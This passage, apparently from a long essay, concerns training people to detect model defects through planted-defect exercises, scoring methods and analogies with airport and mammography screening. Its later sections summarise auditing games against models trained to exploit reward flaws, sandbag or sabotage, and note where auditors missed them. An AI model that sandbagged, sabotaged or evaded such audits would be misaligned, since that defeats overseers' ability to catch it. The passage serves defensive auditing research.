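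An outsider who has kept results from before a suspected change can check a complaint by running the same tasks again. Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's results on 21 programming tasks from 5 May with a new run around 18 May. The model solved 19 tasks in the first run and 18 in the second. The number that passed a code review fell from eight to seven, while the average review score rose. Stet saw a real decline but no broad collapse.

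Even that reading overstates the evidence for the complaint. A model with a constant 90% chance of solving each task would solve 18 or fewer of the 21 about a third of the time. The new run also came after OpenAI's reported fix, so it can't show whether the model had been worse a few days earlier. To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80%, Stet would have had to run about 160 tasks on each date, and do the second run while people were still complaining.

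## Training testers on models with known defects

When users complain that a model has got worse, nobody knows at first whether anything is wrong with it. But if engineers plant a defect in some versions of a model and not in others, they know which versions have the defect before a tester sees them. The tester can then find out within the hour whether their judgment was right, instead of months after a launch or never.

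Airports and breast-screening services already use this idea, because bombs and tumours are too rare for staff to learn from ordinary work how often they miss one. AI researchers have also planted defects in language models, mostly to find out which investigation methods work. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether practising on models with planted defects makes people better at judging models.

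### One exercise, step by step

A company could run the exercise like this:

1. Engineers make 40 versions of one model. They train a defect into 20 of them, such as flattery in ten and invented citations in the other ten. They give the remaining 20 a similar amount of training on harmless material, so that a version isn't suspicious merely because it differs from the original.
2. An organiser who will not talk to the testers measures how often each defect appears, gives every version a random code and keeps the key.
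3. A tester spends an hour alone with one version, then writes down the probability that it is defective, what the defect might be and which replies gave that impression.
4. The organiser reveals the answer. If the version was defective, the tester also sees some replies that show the defect.
5. The tester moves on to another version and never gets the same one twice.
6. At the end, the organiser scores each tester's accuracy and calibration separately for each type of defect.

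The exercise would take a tester about a week. At five launches a year, the tester would wait about eight years for a similar number of public outcomes.

Testers should get the answer after each verdict, because the Czech readers of machine-written text learned when they got answers that way. A company could also withhold the answers from a randomly chosen half of its testers until the end. If the other half did better on the last ten versions, that would be evidence that the feedback had helped.

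Separate scores matter because expertise is usually fractionated. Suppose a tester catches nine of the ten flattering versions and four of the ten with invented citations, and wrongly flags four of the 20 sound ones. The tester is very good at noticing flattery but may be unable to notice invented citations. Someone who flagged versions at random, at the same 20% rate at which this tester flags sound ones, would catch at least four out of ten about 12% of the time. A single combined score of 29 out of 40, or 73%, would make the tester look moderately skilled at everything.

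### Scoring confidence

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines accuracy and confidence in one number. For each version, the organiser takes the probability p that the tester gave to a defect and compares it with the outcome o, which is 1 for a defective version and 0 for a sound one. The score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

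A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows two imaginary testers who judge the same four versions.

| Version | Tester A's probability | A's squared error | Tester B's probability | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Defective | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Sound | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
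| Sound | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.22 | | 0.16 |

Both testers favor the correct answer on three versions and the wrong answer on one. A does better than B on those three, but A's confident mistake on the fourth more than cancels that advantage.

Testers also get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by writing the probability they believe. A tester who believes a version has a 70% chance of being defective can expect a score of 0.21 by writing 70%, and 0.30 by writing 100%.

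Brier scores from different settings are not directly comparable. If only 6% of versions are defective, someone who answers 6% every time scores about 0.06 without examining anything. A tester's score therefore has to be compared with the score from always giving the base rate.

### Inserted images at airports

Many airports use threat image projection, a system that adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the item was a planted image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.

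Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared screeners' scores on the planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item, which corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 85%, compared with 79% overall.

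The planted images therefore measured something useful, but the study doesn't show that they improved anyone's performance. Screeners' average hit rate on planted images rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise particular images, because the airport replaced only some of the images each year. Similarly, a company that reused its planted versions might train testers to recognise those versions.

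The study also gives an idea of how much testing it takes to rank people. Reliability, in this context, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. It reached 0.7 after about 100 images, as long as the images weren't too easy. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula accurately predicted how reliability changed with the number of images:

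r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of one k times as long. If testers differed in skill as much as the screeners did, and versions varied in difficulty as much as the images, 37 verdicts would have a reliability of 0.46. That is enough to distinguish a fairly good tester from a guesser, but a poor basis for ranking two good testers. The usual advice for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, is a reliability of at least 0.8, which would take about 170 verdicts.

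The airport recorded hits and misses but had no usable record of false alarms. A screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect hit rate. An exercise for AI testers therefore needs to include versions of the model without defects, so that false alarms can be counted.

### Test sets for mammogram readers

A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not find out until the cancer appears much later. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* describes clinical audits as the main source of feedback for screening services. Test sets provide feedback faster. *Radiologist Self-training* describes BREAST, an Australian scheme in which radiologists read 60 cases in about two hours, mark where they see cancer and get a summary of their performance.

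*Look how far we have come*, a review of the Australian scheme, reports that regular users became 20% to 31% better at locating cancers. Sensitivity improved in 83% of radiologists and in all the trainees. These gains were measured on the test sets, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with that kind of test. The review also cites a 2022 study of real screening work by Qenam and colleagues. It found that radiologists tended to improve in clinical audits if they also improved on the test sets in specificity (how often they correctly clear healthy women) and in how often their positive calls were right.

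This is the closest evidence that such practice helps on the job, but it shows only an association. Conscientious radiologists may improve both on test sets and in the clinic without one causing the other. To settle the question, a screening service would have to give test sets to some radiologists and not others, then compare their results in the clinic.

British readers must take part in a similar scheme, called PERFORMS. In October 2021, its organisers added an optional set designed to reduce false alarms. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, found that 317 readers who used the set recalled significantly fewer women in the scheme's ordinary round afterwards than in the one before. This suggests that practice can target a particular kind of error, though the comparison was between test rounds, and the later cases may have been easier to clear.

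### When defects are commoner in training than in practice

Mammography test sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which can affect readers' judgment. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* notes that readers tend to recall more cases for further assessment on test sets than they would in practice. Testers may likewise be too quick to see defects right after an exercise in which half the versions were defective.

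If a tester's stated probabilities were well calibrated in the exercise, they can be adjusted to the real defect rate by multiplying the tester's odds by the ratio of the real base-rate odds of a defect to those in training. For example, a tester who trained on a set in which half the versions were defective might give a new version an 80% chance of being defective, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of real candidate versions are defective, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are then 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

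But people are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, according to research cited by Buser and colleagues, and arithmetic can't fix that. Planted images are meant to counteract this by giving airport screeners something to find during a normal shift. An AI company could similarly tell testers that it will occasionally slip a version with a planted defect into their ordinary work, then count how many they catch when they aren't expecting a defect in every other version.

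When planted versions are mixed with real ones, a tester who learns that a version is a real candidate for launch might relax. Baggage screeners who meet threats only as planted images may similarly assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted image. The organiser should therefore not reveal which versions are real until the verdict is final.

### Teams that have examined altered models

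AI researchers call this kind of exercise an auditing game. Anthropic ran an early one in 2025, in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams who didn't know this tried to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

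Access may explain the result better than skill does. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that attempted the same task. Tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to success. Someone who spot-checks a model by chatting to it has the same kind of access as the team that failed.

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, August 2025) reports six rounds in which one team altered a model and another had to tell it from a twin without the defect and work out what was wrong. Four rounds used language models. The investigators solved one of these without hints, but their results in the others depended heavily on knowing where to look. They needed a few hints to find that one model promoted a brand of detergent, and very strong hints to find that another had a gap in its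 knowledge of *Harry Potter*.

In the remaining round, a hint led the investigators to ask for stories about people with cancer. They noticed that one model tended to give these stories happy endings, but they did not find the actual defect, which was that the model claimed incurable diseases could be cured. Similarly, OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o's manner was off but did not identify flattery as the problem.

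The UK AI Security Institute made the task harder by including harmless models designed to mislead the investigators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of three or four people who had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team estimated the probability that each model was doing so. To win outright, it had to give at least 90% to every underperforming model and no more than 50% to any harmless one, and support its accusations with evidence a referee could follow.

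In a simple practice game, questioning the models and reading their answers mostly worked, although the team missed one underperforming model. In the final game, the team classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. It missed one of the two underperforming models and flagged all three harmless ones, some of which had odd but irrelevant habits. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also retrain the models, the team was right about two, one fewer than if it had flagged nothing.

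*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from January 2026. Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and added two models without this training. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations across a wide range of situations. One human researcher, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real pre-launch audits, then had two hours to judge the five models.

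The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. At worst, these figures give a Brier score of 0.10. Flipping a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck. However, it comes from one person and one set of models.

The AI agent's overall reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Detection therefore depended on both the agent's wide search and a person's judgement of particular cases. Treutlein and colleagues warn that subtle sabotage, which looks like honest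 error, would be much harder to catch.

None of these exercises compared experienced testers with novices, or the same people before and after practice. Their results also depended heavily on what the investigators could examine, how well hidden the defect was and whether anyone had told them where to look. Differences in success between exercises are therefore weak evidence about the testers' skill.

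### Repeating the exercise with AI auditors

Human auditing games are expensive because an auditor who has played one knows the answer and can't usefully play it again. Anthropic adds that auditors vary in skill and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. Its AI agents can repeat a game without remembering the answer. A single agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

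Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 altered models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour and had an AI investigator examine each one repeatedly. The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, even with ten guesses per run. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51% for the easiest kind of training to 22% for the hardest.

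The investigator's success also depended heavily on the type of behaviour. Using conversation alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17. It mistook another model's growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation for flattery, even though summaries of that model's conversations described the pattern directly. A tester could easily make the same mistake, which is a good reason to ask testers to name the defect they suspect as well as give a probability.

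AI auditors also raise false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from a model with no planted behaviour, so the correct conclusion was that nothing was hidden. The auditor reached it only 8% of the time when the model's instructions forbade it to deny having goals, and about half the time under two other sets of instructions. An exercise made up entirely of defective models would not have revealed this weakness in a human or AI auditor.

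Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so a company could practise on them at little cost. It could also run an AI auditor on any models it has planted defects in itself and discard those that are trivially easy. But a model that is hard for an AI auditor may not be hard for a person, so the organiser would still need to try the set on a few testers.

### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

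Engineers usually plant a defect by training the model on a narrow set of examples, whereas a natural defect may come from several changes that each looked beneficial, as in the GPT-4o update. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Planting a defect can also leave accidental signs. In one of Balappanawar and colleagues' rounds, the altered model contained added components that its twin lacked, and these identified it as the altered one before anyone examined its behaviour.

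Airports have a similar problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial, which may undermine the method. In an earlier survey cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport to be unrealistic. Scores on planted images still predicted results on the covert tests. Imperfect imitations can be good enough to rank people, but screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of real items, so the scores overstated how much they would catch.

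AI companies could use their own past mistakes as covert tests. OpenAI presumably still has the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and other developers have versions they withdrew or repaired. A company could give these versions to testers who have never used them and check whether the testers who did best on planted defects also do best on natural ones. Many experienced testers would recognise a famous failure, so obscure ones would work better. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the company would know that its training on planted defects was teaching the wrong skill.

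### Recording predictions before a launch

Engineers can plant only defects that somebody has thought of. A prediction log does not have this limit, because testers write down what they expect of a real version before launch and the company scores their predictions afterwards. However, gathering evidence this way takes much longer than with planted defects.

A useful entry names a measure, a date and a probability, such as "There is a 30% chance that at least 5% of user complaints in the first two weeks will mention flattery." "This version is too agreeable" is too vague to score. Testers need to make a forecast for every version, including those that seem fine. Otherwise the log will hold only their worries, and the company will never learn how often they worry about sound versions, which largely determines how much weight to give an objection.

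The log should also record what the company did in response to each warning. If engineers alter a version because of a tester's warning and the predicted complaints never come, the tester may still have been right. The company can score the prediction by running the unaltered version through a large set of test conversations. Otherwise, it should leave the prediction unscored rather than count it as a mistake.

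Kahneman and Klein both support the premortem, a technique that could supply predictions for the log. Members of a team imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. Each then reads out a reason, beginning with the leader. People can produce more criticisms when told that the failure is certain, and the exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts that an organisation tends to suppress once it has committed to a plan. Before a launch, testers could imagine that the company had to withdraw the new version after a week. They would enter each reason in the log with a probability.

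### Turning a hunch into a test

A tester who feels that something is off may have noticed a real cue without being able to name it, as the neonatal nurses did. The nurses' interviewers used cognitive task analysis, a set of semi-structured interview methods for finding out what experts pay attention to. Kahneman and Klein stress that people can't be expected to explain accurately why they made a decision, so the interviewer asks about particular incidents and infers the cues from the answers.

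The interviewer and tester can reread the exact conversation together, which was impossible with the nurses, and find the first reply that seemed wrong. The interviewer might ask what the tester had expected instead, then show the previous version's answer to the same prompt and ask whether it causes the same unease. They can also change one feature of the reply at a time, such as its opening compliment, to see which change makes the unease go away.

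Suppose a tester suspects that a model's new version praises bad business plans. An engineer can turn that suspicion into a repeatable test by giving each version 200 weak plans and counting how many replies recommend going ahead. If the old version does so for 25% of the plans and the new one for 40%, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 500 comparisons. The company can then run the test on every later version, even after the tester has left.

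The test has to use new conversations, because an explanation may fit the conversation that prompted it and still be wrong. Researchers checked the nurses' cues at a second hospital. A company could check a tester's cue on planted versions, since it knows which are defective, and with colleagues who didn't take part in the interview. Many hunches will probably fail these checks, and it helps the tester too to know which ones.

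Written cues don't capture everything an expert knows. Even with the guidebook that Russell and colleagues compiled from their experts' lists, GPT-4o was worse than the experts at recognising machine-written articles. The gap may have come partly from GPT-4o's limits as a reader and partly from things the experts could not put into words.

### When a formula should replace the tester

Once a company has a list of cues, it can combine them into a formula that imitates the tester, as Goldberg did with clinicians in 1970. He used each clinician's past judgements to estimate how much weight that person gave to each of the 11 scales in the personality test. The formulas did better than the clinicians they imitated, which psychologists call the bootstrapping effect. Kahneman and Klein report that a large review by Karelaia and Hogarth found this effect in judgement tasks generally.

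The lens model equation shows when such a formula should beat the person it imitates. A formula built from a person's judgements is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1. It uses only the listed cues, so the second half of the equation disappears and the formula's accuracy is G·Re. The table uses the averages from Kaufmann and colleagues' review (G = 0.63, Re = 0.73, Rs = 0.77) with two values of C, the valid information a person uses but the formulas leave out.

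| Correlation with the truth | C = 0.08, the typical value | C = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Formula built from the judge's verdicts | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Formula fitted to the right answers | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With these averages, the formula beats the judge when C is below about 0.24. A formula should therefore outperform a tester at recognising a familiar fault, such as flattery, from features that a program can count. It should do worse if the tester notices something important that the formula leaves out, such as a new kind of fault.

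A company can build this kind of formula without waiting for outcomes, because it needs only the tester's verdicts. A tester could judge several hundred short batches of replies in a few days, enough to estimate the weights for a handful of cues. Fitting a long list of cues to a few dozen verdicts would mostly capture noise.

Consistency is harmful if the tester's policy is wrong. A formula built from the verdicts of Expert 3, who took slang and contractions for signs of a human author, would have made that mistake every time. With planted defects, the company knows the right answers and can fit the formula to those instead of the tester's verdicts. The last row of the table shows the possible gain, although 0.73 is optimistic for the reasons that apply to Re in general. The formula could also rely on accidental signs of planting, which real defects would not have.

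A new model can make the formula's cues obsolete, just as it can a tester's. The company would have to recheck the formula on versions of each new model with newly planted defects, and someone would have to keep monitoring its performance. Kahneman and Klein warn that this supervision is difficult because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Testers who rely on the formula to detect flattery may gradually stop noticing it themselves, so they should keep recording their own judgments before they see its result.
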